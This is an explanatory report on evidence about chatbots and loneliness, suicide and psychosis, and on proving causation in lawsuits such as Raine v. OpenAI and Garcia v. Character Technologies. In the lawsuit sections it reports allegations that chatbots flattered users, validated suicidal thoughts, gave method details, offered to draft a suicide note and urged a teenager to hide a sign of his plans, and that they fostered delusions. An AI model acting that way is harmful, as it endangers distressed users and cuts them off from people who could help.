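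In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, but the software could not find a stable solution for that model. The results may therefore only show that anxious students value a chatbot's support more than other students do.

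Researchers also disagree about whether lonely people gain or lose more from chatbots. In a survey of older people in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, those who used AI for company were less lonely, and the difference was larger among people with few human ties. But users who depended on it more emotionally were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people, as well as research linking intensive use and weak human support to lower well-being. These findings need not conflict, since isolation could make kind replies more helpful and delusional ones more dangerous because the user has nobody else to listen to.

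### Experiments on loneliness

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot prevents confounding by how isolated they already were. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that a session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Another experiment found reductions over a week. The benefit seemed to depend more on whether people felt heard than on how skilfully the chatbot handled the conversation.

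Longer trials have mostly been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

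*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted a fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal, although Sam's messages contained more empathy than the students'. Li told UBC News (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026) that the team had expected the chatbot to help as much as a person.

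Sam's users did feel better straight after chatting, which may be why short experiments make chatbots look more effective. Fang and colleagues also saw loneliness fall slightly over a month, but everyone in their trial used a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison. The choice of comparison matters here as much as it does in a single case, because a chatbot might help a lonely student more than an empty evening would but less than a classmate would.

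Li's trial was biased in favour of human company because the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory. Few participants were very lonely, so the trial is a poor guide to how a chatbot affects someone with nobody to text. Hedrih (2025) reports a more hopeful result from a Chinese study of severely lonely students, whose loneliness fell more over five months of using Replika than it did among students who received standard psychological support. Dunn still regards the effect on severely lonely people as unknown.

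None of these experiments measured suicide or psychosis. A chatbot could make thousands of people slightly less lonely and still help drive a few of them into crisis, and the average would show only the benefit.

### Users who credit a chatbot with saving them

The most striking evidence of benefit comes from a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month, reported in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). Thirty of them (3%) wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, though no question asked about this.

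The sample was bound to favour the app because it left out people who had given up on Replika within a month and could not include anyone who had died. The study also had no comparison group, and some of the thirty might have got through the same night without the app, by calling a friend or falling asleep.

People can also misjudge what a chatbot has done for them. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their scores on a standard scale of social health showed no matching difference.

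Even if all thirty were right, the credit might not belong to the model. Maples and colleagues collected their data in late 2021, when Replika combined a language model with scripts, some of them written by clinical psychologists. If a user's message contained keywords about suicide, the app immediately referred the user to a crisis line. The survey cannot separate the effect of companionship from the effect of the referral, and it provides little evidence about products without such a referral.

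Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) reports similar accounts but warns that they are only anecdotes. It describes one viral story about ChatGPT saving a life that turned out to be a hoax, apparently written by ChatGPT. An investigator should treat sincere accounts the same way as a family's accusation, because both include a belief about what would have happened without the chatbot. A survivor can at least describe their own intentions, which is a reason to take the thirty students seriously, but not to multiply 3% by the number of chatbot users.

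### Illness, age, care and guns

Earlier mental illness makes it harder to estimate the effect of isolation. *Contribution of perceived loneliness to suicidal thoughts among French university students* surveyed 1,913 students during the COVID-19 pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. Among lonely students, 27.2% had suicidal thoughts, compared with 7.3% of the others. But the lonely students were also more likely to have a history of psychiatric disorders (29.6% compared with 18.6%). If a study of chatbots adjusts for loneliness but not for earlier illness, its estimate of the chatbot's effect could still include the effects of illness.

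Illness may also change how a reply affects someone. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence. One agreeable message might therefore influence them more than it would a healthy user, which would be an interaction between the illness and the model.

There is better evidence on how many adolescents use chatbots for support than on how chatbots affect them. A survey suggests that about 5.4 million young Americans have sought emotional support from a chatbot, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. The share was 22.2% among people aged 18 to 21 and much lower among those aged 12 to 17. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that in another survey of young people, 69% of those who sought support from chatbots used general products such as ChatGPT.

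In the same survey, young people with strong support from family, school and community had fewer problems with AI, according to YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. Support may protect them, or they may have had fewer troubles to begin with. To find out whether age itself matters, researchers would have to compare how similar replies affect teenagers and adults in similar circumstances.

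Like isolation, a lack of mental health care can play more than one causal role. Maples and colleagues cite an estimate that two thirds of people with a known mental disorder never seek professional help. Someone who cannot get an appointment may turn to a chatbot and also get worse because they are untreated, which would make the lack of care a confounder. If someone never asks for help because of the chatbot, the lack of care is a mediator. One young person quoted by YouthREX had not looked for a therapist because it would mean telling their parents, and said, "I don't want to burden them." Nobody knows whether that person would have asked for help without a chatbot to talk to.

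A gun in the home is unlikely to be much of a confounder, because it gives people no reason to use a chatbot. *Human Problems*, an essay on the technology blog Techdirt, notes that guns in the home are strongly associated with higher rates of youth suicide. If a chatbot deepens a crisis and a gun makes the crisis fatal, both are component causes of the death. Locking the gun away might have prevented that death, but this does not make the chatbot any less of a cause.

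### Why suicide is hard to explain and predict

Public health researchers describe suicide as the result of a combination of many factors, including trauma, drug use, isolation, the end of a relationship, money problems and discrimination. Each factor is common, and most people who experience one do not die by suicide. The combination differs from person to person, and no factor appears in every case.

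Prediction is even harder because suicide is rare. Under generous assumptions, a hypothetical questionnaire might identify 90% of the people who will die by suicide in the coming year and wrongly flag only 10% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people with the world's average suicide rate, it would flag about 8 who will die by suicide that year and about 10,000 who will not.

Suicide risk assessments often rely on asking patients whether they intend to harm themselves. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* draws on a *New York Times* article about the weakness of this method. The psychiatrist Igor Galynker lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years, and none had told him what they intended. The article cites a review of published studies in which roughly half the people who died by suicide had denied intending to kill themselves in the preceding week or month.

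Causes can be identified even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. Doctors cannot tell which smokers will develop lung cancer, but comparisons between large groups show that smoking causes it. Poor prediction does rule out confidence about one person, so neither the family nor the company can be sure whether a child would have died without the chatbot.

### The case for blaming conditions, and the reply

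*Human Problems*, by the legal scholars Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers, argues that people have long blamed new media, from the printing press to video games, for older troubles. They point out that Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old in the first suit against Character.AI, showed signs of anxiety and depression, had withdrawn from teachers and other pupils, and was badly short of sleep. Schools underfund counselling, and many families cannot get mental health care. They argue that concentrating on redesigning chatbots will leave these problems in place.

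*Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that saying a chatbot caused a death means claiming that the person's despair would have lifted without it, and the essay finds no evidence for that. This is the strongest part of the case, because it addresses what would have happened without the chatbot, which accusations often leave out.

But the demand is too strict, because the person could have lived even if the despair had not lifted. Surviving one night, or telling a parent instead of a chatbot, might have been enough. And if suicide has no single cause, a chatbot can be one of several. The essay itself allows that some exchanges could make a crisis worse, whereas *Human Problems* goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that technology does not cause suicide.

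The list of Setzer's difficulties has the same problem as the invented table. Lost sleep and withdrawal count as background if they began before he used the app heavily, but if they began afterwards, they may be part of how the app harmed him.

The usual reply to the argument from conditions is that a condition present for years does not explain why someone died in a particular week. This has some force when the person's life was otherwise stable and the chatbot, or the way they used it, had recently changed. But a steady risk can lead to death at any time without a new trigger, and conditions can also change within hours. Marisa Russello, who survived a suicide attempt, had felt overwhelmed at work and had been arguing with her husband, but she was not suicidal when she went to the cinema with him. By the time she got home, she had decided to die.

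Galynker and his colleagues want doctors to look for an acute state they call suicide crisis syndrome, marked by frantic hopelessness along with severe distress, recent social withdrawal and thoughts the person cannot control. Techdirt presents this work as a reason not to blame chatbots. It could equally be a reason to examine their role closely, because it focuses on a person's last days, which may include talking to a chatbot all night.

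Another reply is that vulnerable people will use any product offered to everyone. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent, so use by suicidal people is an ordinary part of the product's use. The useful comparison therefore changes the product and keeps the users as vulnerable as they are, though it could still show no harm.

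## Proving causation in lawsuits over chatbots

A court cannot wait for better data, as researchers can, before deciding whether a chatbot harmed someone. In an American civil case, the plaintiff (the person who sues) must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, so the company wins if the evidence on causation is evenly balanced.

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided, after hearing the evidence, whether a chatbot caused a user's death or illness. Judges have ruled only on procedure and on which claims may go ahead, and some companies have settled. Lawyers on both sides are therefore arguing from rules that courts developed for cases about drugs, asbestos and cars.

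### What a plaintiff has to show

The plaintiff starts with general causation, which is whether the product can cause this kind of harm. In a drug case, the evidence is usually studies comparing people who took the drug with people who did not. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases have no comparable studies for psychosis or suicide. Their experts would have to argue from case reports, tests in which models endorsed delusions, and experiments in which flattering replies made people surer of their beliefs.

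Causation may be easier to prove for suicide than for psychosis, because courts already accept that one person's words can help bring about another's death. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, by text and phone, to end his life, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction. Jurors would need a scientist to testify that encouragement can produce a psychotic illness, but not that it can contribute to a suicide.

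Specific causation means that the product harmed this particular person. Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to it. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it, which is the but-for test. Courts make an exception when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm alone, so the man in the invented case could blame both the forum and the chatbot.

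The ordinary standard of proof still applies. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), a California appeal court held that an expert must be able to call a medical cause probable, not merely possible. A psychiatrist who would grade a chatbot's role as "possible" on a drug-safety scale, as seemed right for the onset of Ms. A's first episode, would struggle to give that testimony, although such grades are not legal tests. Experts usually list every plausible cause and rule out those that do not fit, which works badly when sleep loss, a stimulant and a chatbot all fit.

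A plaintiff who claims that a design was defective must show that the design itself was a substantial factor in causing the harm. California lets a plaintiff prove a defect in two ways. The first is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which the Raines argue, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The second is to weigh the design's risks against its benefits, including whether a safer design was feasible at the time. Under this second test, the plaintiff mainly has to prove that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

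Language models fit awkwardly into this scheme. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no particular line of programming produces a particular reply, and quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses its words. But a plaintiff only has to show that a feasible product would have given better replies, not explain why the model replied as it did. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, the older GPT-4 Turbo gave fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o, so OpenAI already had a model that did better on this test when it launched GPT-4o. The result concerns delusions, however, and is weak evidence about suicide.

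Foreseeability limits liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable company could have expected. The company need not have expected the exact sequence of events or known who would be harmed. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot will find it hard to argue that suicidal users were unforeseeable, particularly if it had already written instructions for how the chatbot should talk to them.

A chatbot company may argue that the user's own act was a superseding cause, meaning that it broke the chain of causation. Courts long treated suicide this way. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is liable if the negligence produced a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to suicide. If the person understood the act and could have refrained, the suicide is a superseding cause and the negligent defendant is not liable. The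 court was stricter with defendants who meant to cause serious distress, holding that they are liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the death.

Applied literally, the rule favours the company when a user planned for weeks and seemed calm. The plaintiffs' best answer is that a user's act can't break the chain of causation if the risk of that act is what made the company's conduct careless. A chatbot that helps a despairing user plan self-harm is dangerous because the user may carry out the plan. Plaintiffs can make the same argument when a user attacks someone else, provided the company had reason to foresee violence.

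### Vulnerable users, misuse and shared fault

Under the eggshell skull rule, a defendant is liable for the full extent of the injury they cause, however vulnerable the victim was. Someone who carelessly knocks over a man with fragile bones owes him for every fracture, even if most people would only have been bruised. A company therefore cannot escape liability by showing that an isolated or depressed user was unusually easy to harm.

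The plaintiff must still prove that the chatbot caused the harm. If the user would have suffered the same harm at the same time without the chatbot, the company owes nothing for it. If the chatbot made an existing illness worse, the company owes damages for the worsening. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder spent ten weeks in hospital instead of two because a chatbot told her to stop her medication. The company would be liable for the extra eight weeks, with no reduction for her diagnosis.

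Companies can also plead misuse. Under California's standard jury instruction, this is a complete defence only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and the misuse should count as the sole cause of the harm. Breaking the terms of use does not by itself meet that standard. People regularly break terms they have never read, and a company that monitors for a forbidden use evidently expects some of it.

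Misuse that falls short of the standard may still count as comparative fault. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the award is reduced accordingly. In another hypothetical case, a jury values a family's financial losses at $1 million and the loss of their son's love and company at $9 million. It assigns 60% of the fault to the chatbot company, 30% to the son and 10% to other people. In California, the company may have to pay all of the financial losses except the son's share ($0.7 million), but only its own 60% of the other losses ($5.4 million), for a total of $6.1 million.

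The percentages of fault that a jury assigns always total 100 because they divide a single whole. This is consistent with the finding that causal shares can total 155%. A jury may decide that the sycophantic model and the user's isolation were both necessary for an episode, and still assign all the fault to the company because the user was not careless in being lonely.

States differ in how a plaintiff's own fault affects the damages they can recover. In California, a plaintiff who was 90% at fault can still recover 10% of the damages. In Florida, a rule in place since 2023 prevents most plaintiffs who were more than half at fault from recovering anything. A jury there could therefore eliminate an award by shifting a few percentage points of blame from the company to the user.

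### Getting an expert in front of the jury

Judges decide which experts the jury may hear. In federal courts, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have asked whether other scientists can test the method, whether they have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results and how widely they accept it. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's highest court told state judges to exclude opinions that are speculative or lack a reasonable basis. California also requires that scientists generally accept a new scientific technique.

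An expert on model behaviour should be able to meet these standards. Other researchers can repeat a test that sends the same messages to two models, and Moore and colleagues measured how often their automatic grader agreed with human raters. An expert who says that GPT-4o caused a man's psychosis would find the standards much harder to meet. The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. An expert would leave such a gap by relying only on a model's worse replies in a test and one person's later illness.

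If a judge excludes the plaintiff's only expert on causation, the case usually ends without a trial. This may happen more often in psychosis claims than in suicide claims, because psychosis claims depend more on medical experts. If so, a low success rate for psychosis claims would partly reflect how little research exists, and would be poor evidence that chatbots are safe.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

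Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawyers say on the Tech Justice Law website that the company recklessly designed a humanlike and psychologically exploitative product and marketed it to children, and that his suicide was the predictable result of months of manipulation by its characters.

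The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025, the court let nearly all of the case proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

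Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive what its chatbots write. The judge held that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that point, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. She also rejected the argument that the app was a service and therefore not subject to product liability. As National Law Review explains, the app counted as a product for these claims because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features.

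Families who sue have a motive to blame deployment design, because a claim about a missing age check or a humanlike persona fits product law more easily than a claim about a sentence the model wrote. They may also hope that such claims avoid Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for publishing other people's content. How a complaint divides blame between model and product is therefore partly a legal tactic, and investigators should not treat it as a finding about cause.

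The companies agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, before any trial, so no jury tested the causal claims by weighing the months of chats against Setzer's anxiety, withdrawal and lack of sleep. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on a technology law blog, that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases end. He also thought the suits might overwhelm the AI industry. A settlement supports neither prediction, since a company may pay to avoid publicity or an unfavourable precedent even if it expects to win on causation.

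### Raine v. OpenAI from both sides

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their son Adam had begun using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and died on 11 April 2025. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his darkest thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note.

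The original complaint also includes message counts. According to Tech Policy Press, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as the teenager did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chatbot tends to write longer messages than a teenager and may mention suicide when it recommends a crisis line. Such referrals are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If ChatGPT made 100 of them and each mentioned suicide once, they would account for only 8% of its mentions. The count doesn't show how many of the other mentions encouraged him, discouraged him or did neither, so someone has to read them.

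In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Carrier Management, 2025). Its lawyers relied on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and the 100-odd referrals to crisis resources and trusted people. They added that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT that people close to him had ignored his repeated requests for help.

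The company also pleaded the defences described above. It attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Its terms of use forbade asking for advice about self-harm. It also blamed Adam for not heeding warnings and others for not responding to his distress, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. If those others include his parents, who are suing, the argument could reduce their damages. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

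Some of these facts matter mainly to cause and others mainly to fault.

| Fact, and who relies on it | Bearing on cause | Bearing on fault |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT (OpenAI) | He was at some risk without it | Little, unless OpenAI could tell that he was vulnerable |
| Over 100 referrals to help (OpenAI) | Referrals alone did not protect him | OpenAI took some precautions |
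| 377 flagged messages (family) | There were chances to step in, which might or might not have worked | OpenAI's systems had detected signs of danger |
| Terms of use forbade the topic (OpenAI) | Almost none | Relevant to misuse and to Adam's share of fault |
| A reply urging him to hide a sign of his plans (family) | It may have closed off a rescue | A careful adviser would not have written it |
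| Changes to the safety rules (family) | They matter if the old rules would have saved him | OpenAI chose to make them |

The family's best evidence on cause is probably ChatGPT's reply about hiding a sign. They allege that Adam wrote that he wanted someone at home to find an object and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out. A different reply at that moment could have brought in another person. His earlier suicidal thoughts do not rebut this argument, because a teenager with a long history of such thoughts can still be rescued. OpenAI's better response would be Adam's own statement that people had ignored his appeals, which suggests that they might have missed this sign too. Jurors would have to decide whether someone would have noticed it, and his relatives could testify about what they saw.

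The family's allegations about safety rules also contain a counterfactual, which is ChatGPT as it allegedly behaved in 2022, when it refused outright to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly instructed the model instead to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation, though also not to encourage self-harm. On 12 February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care in risky situations.

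According to the family, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. This sequence fits their theory, but it also fits a worsening illness that led him to use the chatbot more. OpenAI's records could help distinguish these explanations. If conversations about self-harm grew longer among many users at once after 12 February, the rule change would be a likely cause, but if only Adam's did, a cause in his own life would be more likely. The May 2024 change came before he was a regular user, so his logs contain no earlier period for comparison.

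The dates rule out some better-known explanations. OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o two weeks after Adam's death, so the complaint's charge of sycophancy has to rest on earlier versions of the model. OpenAI began to introduce ChatGPT's broader memory the day before he died, so that feature cannot account for the preceding months, though the older saved-memories feature might.

OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and without enough context. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) explains that it first gave the transcripts to the court under seal, which keeps them from the public. By 17 December 2025, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

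### The cases waiting to be heard

In February 2026, a judge in San Francisco combined the preparation of *Raine* and 11 other suits against OpenAI. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (Superior Court of California, 2026) placed them in a single proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines opposed it. The order did not rule on causation, and it paused the cases until a new judge took over.

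The plaintiffs who asked for coordination all argue that ChatGPT is defective because of its persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, constant prompting to continue and round-the-clock availability. General causation could largely be argued once for all of them, but specific causation would have to be argued case by case because the users were so different. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* notes that five of the original eight suits concern deaths, of people aged from 16 to 48. Four allege that ChatGPT's conduct broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Breaking a safety law can count as negligence in itself, but these plaintiffs would still have to prove that the violation contributed to the death.

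In October 2026, lawyers announced three more suits that they expected to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental health problems, that ChatGPT led him unprompted into conversations about life as suffering, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence bears this out, OpenAI could not use its main argument in *Raine*. But a lack of records does not prove that he had no earlier illness, since teenagers often hide distress, and an unnoticed depression could have first shown itself in his three months of conversations with ChatGPT.

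A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while the state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling addressed the overlap between the federal and state cases, and it did not decide causation either.

In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father similarly alleges that Gemini manipulated his son into suicide. According to the complaint, the son, who was 36, came to believe that Gemini was his sentient wife. The family therefore has to prove both that Gemini's replies caused the delusion and that the delusion caused his death. Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times, much as OpenAI says of ChatGPT in *Raine*. AI Law Wiki lists a first case-management conference for June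 2026, and the court does not seem to have ruled on causation since.

In the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the chatbot's user harmed other people. The plaintiffs must show that ChatGPT contributed to the gunman's decision or ability to attack, and that his crime did not relieve the company of responsibility. One of the suits, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, was brought on behalf of a victim. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known about his plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. A court could accept these arguments about foreseeability and duty without deciding how the chats affected him. Defences based on a user's own conduct are weaker here because the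 people he shot had not misused the chatbot.

Plaintiffs in these suits don't have to say how much of the harm came from the model's weights and how much from the app. OpenAI made both, so its lawyers gain little by blaming one instead of the other. Defendants have more reason to separate the two when different companies supply the model and the app, as in *Garcia*, where the plaintiff also sued Google.

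### Why a state can sue without proving a death

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it misled consumers about the risks. OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders.

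Consumer protection laws make such cases easier to prove. In general, a state has to show that a company made a claim to the public, that the claim was false or likely to mislead, and that it mattered to ordinary consumers. Misleading people is itself the violation, so the state does not have to show that anyone fell ill. Courts can impose a civil penalty for each violation and order the company to change its conduct to protect future users.

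If a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed that it often handled messages about self-harm badly, a state could use the advertisement and the tests to prove that the claim was misleading. It would not have to prove that an honest advertisement would have saved a teenager's life. Studies that compare models' replies are well suited to such cases, because it matters much less that they don't show whether worse replies lead to worse outcomes.

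Causation still matters to some of the claims that eight U.S. states have brought against OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want damages as well as penalties and court orders. Damages normally require a loss that the deception caused. Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT coaches people to hurt others or die by suicide, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). If OpenAI's promises were vague, a state may have to prove that the product is dangerous to show that they were false. Some of the states also want courts to restrict work on self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models share human values, but that request has little to do with any user's injury.

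If a state won a case against OpenAI for misleading parents about ChatGPT, the finding would not establish that ChatGPT killed anyone, and a family could not rely on it alone to prove specific causation.

### What juries decided about social media

Juries have already decided similar questions about social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered the case of a 20-year-old woman, known in court papers as K.G.M., who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Meta, which owns Instagram, argued that her difficulties came from her home life and had begun before she used social media. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and found that it was. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment.

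The verdict shows that a plaintiff with earlier troubles can still win under the substantial factor test. It does not show how much of this plaintiff's distress the apps caused, because the test does not require jurors to estimate that, and the 70/30 split divides responsibility only between the two companies. The verdict also does not bind later juries. The case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps the parties in thousands of similar suits judge what their claims are worth.

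The same month, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for violating the state's consumer protection law. That jury did not have to trace any one child's illness to an app. Civil penalties can also exceed the damages in a personal claim, because they can multiply with every violation while the damages are limited by a single injury.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children to Facebook and Instagram. The Associated Press reports that the agreement ended a trial over teenage addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. Like the *Garcia* settlement, it produced no finding on causation. The amount reflects both how much Meta could have lost and how likely it was to lose.

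In September 2026, social media companies and the teenagers suing them disputed whether jurors in the next Californian trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Violence at home could explain a teenager's depression without social media, so excluding the evidence might mislead the jury. But the violence could also have driven the teenager to the apps, and hearing about it could turn jurors against a family for reasons unrelated to the claim. Judges in the chatbot cases will face the same choice over evidence about parents, drugs and earlier illness.

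Chatbot plaintiffs have one clear advantage over K.G.M. A chat log records what the product told the user about the act that followed, while an addictive feed leaves a record only of what someone watched. But chatbot plaintiffs have less research to rely on, because researchers have studied social media and adolescents for well over a decade and have barely begun to study chatbots.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

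The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, eases the burden of proof for people harmed by complex products. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products. The new rules therefore cannot help anyone harmed by GPT-4o in ChatGPT, because OpenAI retired the model there in February 2026.

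The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and online software. In the Californian proceeding, by contrast, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. Compensable harm in the EU includes death and medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a psychotic episode should qualify but ordinary distress should not.

Under the directive, an injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But if the person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. For a chatbot, that could mean logs, system prompts, test results and records of which version was running. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

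The directive also tells courts to presume certain things unless the company disproves them:

- *The product was defective* if the company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- *The defect caused the damage* if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
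- *Either or both* if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the person shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

A company that withholds its logs therefore risks a presumption of defect, but that presumption does not establish causation. Suppose the man in the invented case sues in an EU country, and the court presumes a defect because the company will not disclose its tests for sycophancy. He must still persuade the court that psychosis is typically consistent with a sycophantic model, which current research does not establish. He would do better to argue that causation is too complex for him to prove, because nobody outside the company can reconstruct how the replies affected him, and that a causal link is at least likely given his log and his good health beforehand. The company could then try to rebut a presumption of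 causation, for instance with evidence that his suspicions were fixed before the first chat.

The directive also limits some of the defences that OpenAI raised in *Raine*. A third party's contribution to the damage, whether by act or omission, does not reduce a company's liability to the injured person, although the injured person's own fault still can. The failure of friends or teachers to respond would therefore not reduce an award.

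A company's best objection may be that its chatbot is a product but the words it writes are not. The directive's introductory text says that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A court could decide that a chatbot's advice is information too. It could equally decide that a program that produces dangerous replies to a distressed user is defective software, much as a satnav that directs drivers into a river would be. Until a court rules on this, European claimants will probably do as Garcia did and base their claims on the product's design.

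## Deciding who should answer for the harm

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a lonely colleague about a companion app. Over the following months, its chatbot encourages a delusion that leads to him losing his job. He would never have used the app without her suggestion, so her remark passes the but-for test. Few people would hold her accountable, because she did nothing wrong and had no reason to expect his illness.

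Suppose the company behind the app promised that a trained person would read any message about suicide within five minutes, but hired nobody to do it. Another user sends such a message and dies before anyone could have read it. The broken promise made no difference to this death, but the company should still have to explain the breach and face a penalty.

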